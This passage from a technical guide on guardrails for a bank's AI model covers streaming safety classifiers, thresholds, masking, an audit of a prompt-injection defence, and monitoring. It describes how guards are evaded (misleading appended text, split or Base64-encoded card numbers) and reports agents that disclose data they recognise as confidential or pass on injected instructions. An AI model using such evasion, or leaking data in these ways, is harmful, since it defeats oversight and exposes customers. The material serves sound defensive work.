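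Incomplete text is also harder to judge. Yu and colleagues tested this on StreamSafe, their own collection of responses, many of which include the model's reasoning. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard for complete responses, had an F1 of 95.3% when it judged whole responses. When it judged the text so far after every sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses at least once. SentGuard flagged only about 5%, but its training data included incomplete responses from the same collection.

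A guardrail can reduce false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row. If scores were independent and each token had a $q$ = 0.1% chance of a false high score, requiring two consecutive high scores would reduce false alarms on 500-token responses from 39% to about 0.05%. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context. If half of the false spikes last for at least two tokens, the rate falls only to about 22%.

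*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a weaker version of this rule that stops the model after a set number of harmful tokens in total, even if they are far apart. Under the same assumption of independence, a limit of two would leave a false-alarm rate of 9%.

Requiring $m$ consecutive high scores delays the alarm by at least $m-1$ tokens. With $m = 20$, the reader sees 19 more tokens, or about 0.4 seconds of text. That delay may be acceptable for a long set of attack instructions, where each further step adds to the harm. The rule works poorly for a four-digit PIN, because the reader would see the whole PIN, and the alarm would never trigger if the scores fell again after it.

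The bank can set the threshold without estimating $q$ or the correlation between tokens. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, choose it by limiting the share of harmless responses that ever raise an alarm. For a limit of 1%, the bank could take 2,000 harmless responses, find the highest token score in each and choose a threshold that at most 20 of these scores reach. If an alarm requires $m$ high scores in a row, the bank should instead find the highest level at which each response's scores stay for $m$ consecutive tokens. The sample has to include long responses, or the threshold will be too low for them.

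*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar rule, which applies one fixed threshold to the whole response and raises an alarm the first time the risk score crosses it.

### Qwen3Guard and its "controversial" label

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's family of guard models, which come in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or response and writes a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy.

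Too few training examples were labelled "controversial", so the researchers used disagreements between two models to find more. They trained both models on one half of the data, one with a larger share of safe examples and the other with a larger share of unsafe ones. Both models then judged the other half, and the researchers labelled an example "controversial" if the verdicts differed. Finally, they swapped the halves and repeated the process.

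An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The choice matters most for prompts. On one test set, the largest model's F1 was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On a more permissive set, it was 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The report's headline averages use the better mode for each test, so an operator who must choose one mode in advance should expect somewhat lower results.

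The "controversial" label doesn't suit the bank's warn band, because the label marks disagreement over what is acceptable, while the warn band is for uncertainty about whether a leak exists. Everyone may agree that showing another customer's card number is wrong even if the guard can't determine whose number it is.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate language model that gives each new token one of the three labels as the response is generated. To train it, the researchers had to find where each harmful response became harmful. They cut the response off after each token and had several language models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text so far as unsafe. The second condition was necessary because some models continue harmless text in a harmful way.

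The streaming guard raises an alarm only after it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. Its average F1 on English responses is two to three points below that of Qwen3Guard-Gen. In a test on 813 unsafe responses where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the guard's first alarm fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time, though the reader may already have seen most of the sentence by then.

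In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) tested the smallest streaming version on the same 813 responses, with thresholds that limited false alarms. They compared it with two methods that need less computation. SingProbe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the model writing the response. Their own method, ToRA, runs a lightly modified copy of that model's upper layers alongside the original, and the copy shares the original's weights and stored context.

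| Guard | Caught at 5% false alarms | Median delay | Caught at 1% false alarms | Median delay | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens | 84–89% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens | 3–4% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens | 1–2% |

When false alarms were reduced from 5% to 1%, every guard lost more than 20 percentage points of recall and reacted later. Even a delay of seven tokens is too long to protect short data. Some models write each digit as a separate token, so a guard that reacts seven tokens late would let through seven digits of a card number.

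Qwen3Guard-Stream's added time looks so large because the model writing the responses also had only 0.6 billion parameters. The guard increased the time per token from about 3.0 to 5.5 milliseconds, and the same increase would matter less with a large, slow model. ToRA's low overhead depends on computing capacity that is idle when a local model serves one user, and a busy server may have much less spare capacity. ToRA also learned where unsafe text begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels, so it isn't an independent alternative.

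### PGuard

The classifiers in *PGuard* read three layers of the model generating the response and learn how much weight to give each layer at every token. The simplest version judges each token's state by itself. The other two also track earlier text, one with running averages over shorter and longer stretches and the other with a GRU, a small network that updates a summary after every token.

These are results from *PGuard*'s own tests. The false alarms are on two collections of everyday conversations:

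| Guard | Average F1 on responses | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 86.6% | 2.20% |
| PGuard with GRU, on Qwen3.5-9B | 86.0% | 2.47% |
| PGuard with running averages, on Qwen3.5-9B | 83.3% | 2.65% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 83.0% | 1.03% |
| PGuard without memory, on Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5% | 2.79% |

The GRU version's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes entirely from one of the eight test sets, S-Eval. On the other seven, the two average 85.7% and 85.8%, respectively. PGuard also flags more than twice as many harmless responses, which at the bank would be about 2,460 a day, compared with 1,020 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

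PGuard still does far better than some other guards that read internal states. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a guard of this kind that needs no token-level training labels. In *PGuard*'s tests, NExT-Guard flagged 44% of harmless responses to questions that only sound dangerous, while PGuard flagged 4% to 7%. However, the *PGuard* researchers had to choose NExT-Guard's threshold themselves.

PGuard's main advantage is that it slows generation very little. Across three models with up to 122 billion parameters, it increased the time to the first token by at most 3.6% and the time for each later token by at most 3.1%. This is partly because it calculates scores only every ten tokens, though it updates its memory at every token. A score can therefore come up to nine tokens late, or 0.18 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Requiring two high scores in a row would add ten more tokens of delay.

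The versions with memory give steadier scores. On S-Eval, over 95% of the responses flagged by the running-average versions had at least 20 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5. Requiring such a run before flagging a response would therefore lose few of those detections, but this result doesn't show how many false alarms it would remove.

According to *PGuard*, 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected triggered an alarm within the first tenth of their length. This doesn't show that the alarm came before the harm, and De Negri and colleagues criticise an earlier study for not establishing that order either. In their own tests on models that get stuck repeating themselves, a rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit separated failed responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it could never have warned of a failure in advance. PGuard's GRU also starts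 from a summary of the user's request, so a harmful request may have triggered some of the early alarms.

A slower guard that writes out its reasoning can check PGuard's alarms. PGuard flagged 0.215% of everyday responses, and the second guard confirmed only about a quarter of those. Checking only the flagged responses saves almost all of the second guard's work, but it can't catch leaks that PGuard missed. *FreoStream* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that stops the model only if the second check also finds the text unsafe. The model keeps writing during that check, so the application has to hold back the new text or the reader may see more of the leak.

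PGuard needs access to the model's internal states and has to be trained again for each model. A bank that uses a commercial model through an online interface usually can't install it. PGuard also leaves the handling of alarms to the application.

### Repairing, masking and aborting

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose guardrail, Guard, handles complete and streamed responses differently. If a complete response fails a check, Guard can send it back to the model for revision and check the new version before delivering it. In streaming mode, Guard buffers one sentence at a time and releases each one once it passes the check. At the first violation, it aborts the stream and sends a refusal.

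Guard doesn't attempt repairs in a stream because the reader may already have seen earlier parts of the answer. Rewriting the answer would require an application that can take back text it has shown. But the sentence that failed the check is still in the buffer, so a guardrail could mask a card number in it and continue. Aborting makes more sense when the sentence reveals a confidential plan, because the model will probably go on to explain it.

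The Qwen researchers also tested a system that went back a short way when Qwen3Guard-Stream raised an alarm. It held 40 tokens in a buffer, discarded the unsafe text and let the model try again up to five times. With a small model that did not write out its reasoning first, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger model. Users waited for 70 extra tokens on average, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. If the alarm is for a leak, the application should remove the other customer's record from the context before the model tries again, as with complete responses.

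LangChain's output check masks the stream itself and covers several routes by which the same value could reach a screen or another program:

| Part of the stream | What LangChain masks |
|---|---|
| Text | Each new piece of the model's answer |
| Tool calls | The arguments, both while the model writes them and in their final form |
| Tool activity | Inputs, partial and final outputs, and error messages |
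| State snapshots | The messages in a copy of the agent's current state |

An application may receive a snapshot of the whole conversation after each step. If LangChain did not check these snapshots, a card number it had masked in the streamed text could reappear in them. LangChain masks only the copy sent to the application and leaves the stored state unchanged. A separate step after the model call cleans the stored messages, and LangChain treats that step as the main protection.

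CodSpeed's *feat(langchain): redact streamed PII in flight on `PIIMiddleware`*, a performance report, lists successive changes that offer some useful warnings for anyone building such a filter. The developers removed a rule that released text at every space, which would have been risky for card numbers written in groups of four. They then ran detection on all the text received so far, closed a gap that let streamed text bypass the "block" setting, and also held back the end of unfinished tool-call arguments.

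### When a response stops midway

A cut-off answer can reveal what the guardrail was trying to hide. If a guard that scores every token stops the response to Daniel after "Our fraud team suspects her", he has already learned of the suspicion. With sentence buffering, he would see only the first sentence, which says the transfer is on hold. A partial answer can also mislead, for example if it says "You can cancel the payment" but the guardrail removed "unless it has already left your account".

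Anthropic's advice on cleaning up the conversation history after a refusal also applies to answers cut off midway. The application has to check why the text ended, or it may present a partial answer as complete.

The bank should replace the fragment with a neutral message on the screen and in the history, as it would for a blocked response. If the response includes an unfinished tool call, the application must not run it. Removing text from the screen doesn't undo a disclosure, so the bank should also record which types of data Daniel had already received. If he saw twelve digits of Joan Pike's card number, the bank may need to replace her card even though the guardrail reported a successful block.

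## Testing the guardrail and keeping its thresholds valid

A guardrail can mask 95% of the sensitive spans in a test and still leave a leak in half of the responses. These ten invented responses all contain data the reader must not see:

| Response | Sensitive spans | Masked | Left readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff list of a business customer | 42 | 42 | Nothing |
| Payment history | 30 | 30 | Nothing |
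| Joint-account summary | 8 | 8 | Nothing |
| Complaint | 4 | 3 | A surname |
| Transfer on hold | 4 | 3 | A card number |
| Loan application | 3 | 2 | A street address |
| Change of address | 3 | 2 | A phone number |
| Online banking problem | 2 | 1 | An email address |
| Lost card | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Standing order | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Total | 100 | 95 | Something in 5 of 10 |

The two longest responses contain 72 of the 100 spans, and the guardrail masked all 72. It left sensitive data readable in five of the other eight responses. Customers receive whole responses, so the bank should report span recall together with the share of responses containing sensitive data that the guardrail masked completely, here 50%. It should also count misses by data type, since a readable card number is worse than a readable surname.

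Real tests show the same gap. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a system that replaces sensitive fields before an AI agent can see them. The system found 99.2% of the fields, but it found every field in only 879 of 996 tasks (88%). Each task had about 45 fields, so if the misses had been independent, only 70% of the tasks would have been fully covered. The misses were clustered, with about three in each affected task.

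In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested pattern matching on 100 synthetic résumés. It caught 88.9% of the personal details but missed the referee's name every time, so no résumé was fully redacted. Adding an entity recogniser raised the detection rate to 100%, but this result is weaker than it looks because the 100 referees share only five names.

### What counts as masked, and what masking costs

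Many tests use overlap scoring, which counts a span as found if the detector marks any part of it. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) gives an example where spaCy, an open-source recogniser, marked the "555" of a phone number and left "987-6543" readable. Overlap scoring counted this as a success, though such errors were rare.

A test can also be too strict. In *LeakageBench* (2026), Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov asked redaction systems to draw boxes around personal data on 500 images of business documents. Even the best systems failed on at least one name, contact detail or reference number on 96.8% of the pages. However, a box counted only if it fit the data closely, so an oversized box would fail even though it hid the text. The share of pages with personal data left readable is therefore probably lower.

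For text, the bank can avoid both problems by searching the delivered response for each sensitive value and for any five consecutive digits of it. This search misses paraphrases. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested a filter that deleted forbidden phrases from notes passed between AI agents. Exact matches fell to 0 of 288, but people who read the riskiest notes still found leaks in their meaning. So someone also has to read part of the bank's test set.

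The harmless half of the test should include numbers that resemble sensitive data. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), every false block came from such a number, for example a 16-digit order reference that the guardrail misclassified as a card number. The error rate on a set like this shows where the guardrail is weak, but the bank needs a random sample of real responses to estimate how often it will err on ordinary traffic. The bank should count altered and withheld responses separately, because wrongly blocking a response does far more harm than wrongly masking part of it.

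Masked responses should be tested separately for usefulness. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a language model compared answers to original prompts with answers to masked ones, and preferred the answers to the original prompts 75% to 80% of the time. But this preference doesn't show whether the masked version was good enough. The bank could instead give employees 200 masked responses and ask what the customer should do next. If they answer correctly for 171, compared with 190 for the unmasked originals, masking has made 10% of the useful responses useless.

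### The CASCADE audit

A guardrail with a warn band has a third outcome besides releasing and blocking, and its published error rate depends on how the tester counts it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* shows how large the effect can be. It audits CASCADE, which screens text for hidden instructions before an AI agent's tools receive it and can allow a text, refer it to a person or block it. CASCADE's own developers went through its decisions on 5,000 texts one by one, with and without a second model that reviews some of the referrals:

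| Outcome | Attacks | Harmless texts | Attacks, with second model | Harmless texts, with second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 | 182 | 1,343 |
| Referred to a person | 3,269 | 155 | 1,826 | 106 |
| Blocked | 28 | 23 | 1,471 | 72 |
| Total | 3,479 | 1,521 | 3,479 | 1,521 |

Without the second model, recall is 94.77% and the false-positive rate is 11.70% if referrals count as positives. If only blocks count, recall is 0.80% and the false-positive rate is 1.51%. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise 95% recall or 1.5% false positives from the same run, but either claim would omit that CASCADE referred 68.5% of all texts to a person. Most of the test texts were attacks, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer referrals. But CASCADE also referred 10% of the harmless texts, which would be about 10,000 a day at the bank.

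The second model, a local version of Llama 3, processed 1,628 of the referred texts, taking about 2.5 seconds for each. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them correctly. This reduced the share of texts waiting for human review to 38.6% and raised the precision of blocks from 55% to 95%, but it also increased the number of harmless texts blocked from 23 to 72. Recall and the false-positive rate don't show any of these changes if referrals count as positives, because both stay the same.

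The second model classified 90 texts as not malicious, but another rule in CASCADE kept all 90 in the queue, so the model never released a text. Following its classifications would have released 57 harmless texts and 33 attacks.

#### Test texts that reveal the answer

About two thirds of the 5,000 texts consist of another text placed inside one of five fixed templates. Four of the templates appear only around attacks and contain suspicious phrases of their own, such as "hidden instruction", while the fifth appears only around harmless texts. A rule that checks only the template would catch 73% of the attacks with no false positives. CASCADE's separate rule engine, with 93 patterns, caught 61%.

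Because most of the original texts are also in the test, the developers could compare the same text with and without its template. CASCADE flagged 21.2% of the harmless texts without the template and 3.2% with it. For attacks, the template raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0%. On the 1,255 distinct texts without templates, recall was 85.8% and the false-positive rate was 21.1%, both clearly worse than the overall figures.

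The bank could make the same mistake. If it creates test leaks by inserting card numbers into five stock sentences that never appear in the harmless responses, a guard model can score well by recognising the sentences. The bank should also put harmless values, such as the reader's own card number, into the same sentences.

#### Thresholds that stopped working

According to its documentation, CASCADE blocks every text that scores at least 0.49. In the run without the second model, this rule blocked 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the remaining 4,952. Twelve of the 24 blocked attacks appeared again later, word for word, and CASCADE referred them instead of blocking them. This happened because the component that supplies the thresholds uses different values during a warm-up period, which lasts 50 requests by default.

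All later blocks in that run came from another part of the system, a guard meant for outputs. CASCADE ran it on the first 100 characters of each input, where it reacted to words such as "password". It caused all 23 wrong blocks, one of which stopped a question about resetting a forgotten password.

The developers couldn't fully reconstruct the thresholds from the records either. The code contains four different values for the review threshold, and CASCADE logged one component's score instead of the combined score it used to decide. A guardrail should therefore log the final score and the thresholds it applied to each response. The bank can also run the same 100 responses through the guardrail at the start, middle and end of a test to see if the decisions change.

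The test covered only inputs and used the same texts the developers had tuned CASCADE on. The counting problem, however, affects any guardrail with more than two outcomes.

### A format for the results

A table with one column per outcome solves most of this. Suppose the bank tests its guardrail on 300 leaky and 3,000 harmless responses:

| | Released unchanged | Masked and sent | Held | Blocked |
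|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 leaky responses | 6 | 159, of which 9 still leak | 45 | 90 |
| 3,000 harmless responses | 2,880 | 60 | 45 | 15 |

Fifteen leaky responses (5%) reach the reader, plus any that reviewers release by mistake. The guardrail alters 2% of the harmless responses, holds 1.5% and blocks 0.5%.

The bank then has to apply these rates to its real traffic. On that traffic, the guardrail would hold about 1,570 responses a day. It would block 150 leaks and about 500 harmless responses a day, so only 23% of its blocks would be right, compared with 86% in the test.

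Next to the table, the bank should state the thresholds and how it chose them, including which data it used. It should also give separate results for real, invented and template-based responses, because the CASCADE audit found large differences between them.

Error rates must come from applying the actual threshold and counting the errors. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that the public code for a guardrail called DonkeyRail estimated them by interpolating between neighbouring thresholds. For one version, this method gave 50% as the share of harmless cases flagged, while direct counting gave 1.5% (23 of 1,500).

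### How many test responses are enough

Suppose the guardrail catches all 300 leaks in a test. If its true miss rate is $m$, the probability of such a perfect result is $(1-m)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

The bank can therefore say only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of test leaks gives a close approximation of this upper limit.

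| Test leaks, none missed | Miss rate still possible | Missed leaks a day at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 130 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 15 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

One miss among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and five misses raise it to about 3.5%. The calculation applies to each data type separately. If only ten of the 300 leaks are passport numbers, the guardrail could still miss a quarter of all passport numbers even if it catches all ten.

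It also assumes that the leaks are independent examples. The bank may learn little more from 300 leaks made from 30 sentences than it would from 30 leaks. In the CASCADE audit, the 5,000 texts fell into 1,286 groups of related texts, so the developers had to widen their error margins.

The bank needs one set of leaks for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* split its data in half 500 times, chose a threshold that missed 5% of the positive examples in one half, and measured the miss rate on the other. That rate exceeded 5% in about half of the splits. In the worst one in twenty splits, it reached 6% to 8% with 800 positive examples and 10% to 17% with 100 to 200.

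### Finding missed leaks in live traffic

Most missed leaks go unreported because the customer who sees someone else's data may not notice or may keep quiet, so the bank has to look for them among the responses the guardrail released.

Randomly sampling released responses is a very inefficient way to find missed leaks. If the guardrail releases about 98,500 responses a day and 25 of them contain leaks, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of including at least one leak. The bank would have to read nearly 12,000 responses to have a 95% chance of finding one.

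A sample of released responses can find more leaks by concentrating on those that scored just below the warn threshold. Suppose people read 500 of the 2,000 highest-scoring releases and find three leaks, which suggests about 12 among those 2,000. They also read 500 of the other 96,500 and find none. This second result provides almost no reassurance, because it is compatible with a leak rate of 0.6%, or more than 570 leaks a day. The sample is good at finding leaks that scored just below the threshold but can't rule out leaks that the detectors scored close to zero.

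The bank can check every response for data it holds in its records by running a slower program overnight. The program can search the day's released text for card numbers, addresses and names belonging to anyone except the person who received it. Because no customer is waiting, it can also remove spaces, join consecutive messages and decode Base64, so it would find the card number that Daniel requested in two halves.

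A language model can help label the responses that remain, provided people check its work. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), people checked a model's judgements on 10% of the agents' runs. They also noticed that some agents recognised information as confidential and still disclosed it in a message or a tool call. The bank's sample should therefore include tool calls and files as well as chat text.

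#### Planted data

The bank can also detect leaks by adding invented customers to its database, each with a name, address and card number that no one else has. If one of these values appears in a response to a real customer, the bank knows that the guardrail missed a leak, without anyone having to judge the text.

Such accidents may be too rare to measure recall, so the bank also needs test accounts. Every day, a program can hold a few hundred conversations in which the assistant receives an invented customer's record and has to repeat parts of it. The responses go through the same guardrail as those to real users, and the program counts how many of the invented values get through. The program should vary the language, layout and wording of the conversations, and the guardrail must not have a list of the invented values.

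A test that plants secrets has to search the responses for their exact values. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) compared leak detectors on 26,854 stored responses from such tests. A detector that looked only for text in the right format flagged 11,400 responses, but in 4,974 of them the value did not match the planted secret. Its precision was therefore only 56%, although its recall was perfect by design.

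Planted data measures how well the guardrail handles the kinds of leaks the bank has thought of. Random sampling is slow, but it is still necessary for measuring how well the guardrail handles other kinds.

### Published benchmark results

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples, based on over 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies. Each harmful example has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. With equal numbers of both, recall $R$ and F1 determine the false-positive rate:

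$$\text{FPR} = \frac{2R}{F_1} - 1 - R$$

Applied to the published scores, and assuming that each domain is balanced, this gives approximately:

| Guard | Finance: recall | Finance: harmless flagged | GDPR: recall | GDPR: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 3B (IBM) | 86% | 4% | 88% | 37% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 77% | 1% | 90% | 81% |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 63% | 1% | 85% | 23% |
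| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 83% | 74% | 60% | 27% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (AWS) | 53% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

On examples about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, WildGuard has the highest recall of all 19 guards, but it also appears to flag four in five harmless examples. Its F1 of 66.4% is just below the 66.7% that a guard would get by flagging everything. In finance, it flags almost no harmless examples. A bank that saw only the recall figures would choose WildGuard for privacy, where it is nearly useless, and might overlook it for finance.

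Kang and colleagues conclude that guards are biased towards missing violations, because their average precision on social media examples was 70% and their average recall only 48%. Those averages also imply that the guards flagged about 20% of the harmless examples. At the bank, these guards would miss too many violations and also raise too many false alarms, nearly 20,000 a day.

The guards were also easy to deceive. Kang and colleagues took examples that the five best guards had all caught and added text designed to mislead the guards. WildGuard then missed 20% of the examples, and the 5B version of Granite Guardian missed 93%. A customer might be able to attack an output guardrail by asking the assistant to end its answer with such text.

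*POLY-GUARD* tests whether a text breaks a policy. Recognising another customer's data is a different task, and general models can be poor at it. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* tested the probability model Jev on texts in which placeholders had replaced the personal data. Jev still flagged 66% of them as containing personal data, and 63% when the texts used neutral phrases such as "their phone number" instead of placeholders. The bank's guardrail scores responses after masking, so the bank should check that its guard model doesn't react to the masks themselves.

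### Introducing the guardrail in steps

A new guardrail should begin in log-only mode and record what it would have done to each response. The trial should last long enough to include unusual days, such as the end of the month, when customers ask more about payments.

The bank shouldn't start in log-only mode for data that must not be exposed even once. It can enforce its hard rule for private keys from the first day. If it is replacing an older guardrail, the old one should stay active during the trial.

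The bank then compares the new guardrail with the old one on the same responses. It can save a lot of work by labelling only the responses on which they disagree. Suppose the old guardrail acts on 1,445 responses, the new one acts on 1,300, and 1,100 responses are in both groups. People need to label the 545 responses that only one guardrail acts on to find out which makes fewer errors. This can't reveal leaks that both miss, so the bank also has to compare them on planted data.

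Next, the bank turns on enforcement for one data type at a time. Card numbers that match another customer's record are a good start, since the guardrail can verify them. Names should come late, because a recogniser's score is weak evidence of whether a name is a leak. For each type, the bank can begin with 5% of conversations to see how customers react to the masks and how quickly employees clear the queue, which a log can't show.

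After that, people should read a sample of the masked and blocked responses every week, along with customer complaints. Each confirmed error becomes a new test case. The bank should reserve some of these cases for testing and never use them to adjust the thresholds, or the guardrail will look more accurate than it is.

### When to set new thresholds

As with the PGuard classifiers, a threshold may not carry over from one model to another. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, trained six models to decide when an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation. For each one, they found the threshold at which it would interrupt at 2% of the moments when no hint was needed:

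| Model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Recall at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 0.205 | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.355 | 65.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.680 | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.710 | 69.8% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 0.725 | 69.1% |

The highest threshold is 3.5 times the lowest. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered the smallest Gemma model's F1 by 28 points. Finding leaks is a different task from offering hints, but leak detectors very likely have the same problem because it comes from how models' scores are distributed.

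Calibrating the scores would put the models on one scale, but each model needs its own correction. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more accurate probabilities. RoBERTa-large ranked the moments best but had the largest calibration error, 30%, compared with 4% for the larger Gemma model. When the bank replaces a detector, it can keep thresholds it derived from costs, but it has to fit a new correction before using them.

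A threshold can become invalid when the text changes, even if the detector stays the same. DonkeyRail compares an AI agent's reply with the emails the agent has read, to catch copied instructions. Xiao set its thresholds on 192 legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models, and none caused a false alarm. With new request templates and email formats, DonkeyRail flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol. At that setting, it also caught only 1 of the 19 GPT-6 Luna replies that spread an instruction to later agents.

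Half of the legitimate requests asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged every reply that fully carried out such a request. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more capable assistant, fully carried out far more of them and therefore caused more false alarms. A bank that checks responses for copied passages could also see more false alarms after upgrading its assistant, even with the guardrail unchanged.

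The bank may therefore need new thresholds or a new correction after a change to a detector, the assistant's model or instructions, the documents it retrieves, or the languages and products it covers. Some changes happen without notice, such as a new type of account number or a sudden rise in fraud enquiries. The bank can detect many of these without labels by tracking the share of responses that score above each threshold, separately for each data type. If the share doubles, people should label 100 of the flagged responses to see whether leaks or false alarms have increased. The bank should also investigate a sudden fall, because a detector that has stopped working produces no alarms.

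Suppliers can also change a hosted model. The bank can send it the same 1,000 stored responses every day and compare the verdicts. A few differences are normal. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* found that Jev changed 5 of 1,080 decisions from one day to the next under the same version number. If 50 verdicts change overnight, the bank should rerun its labelled tests before it relies on the old thresholds.
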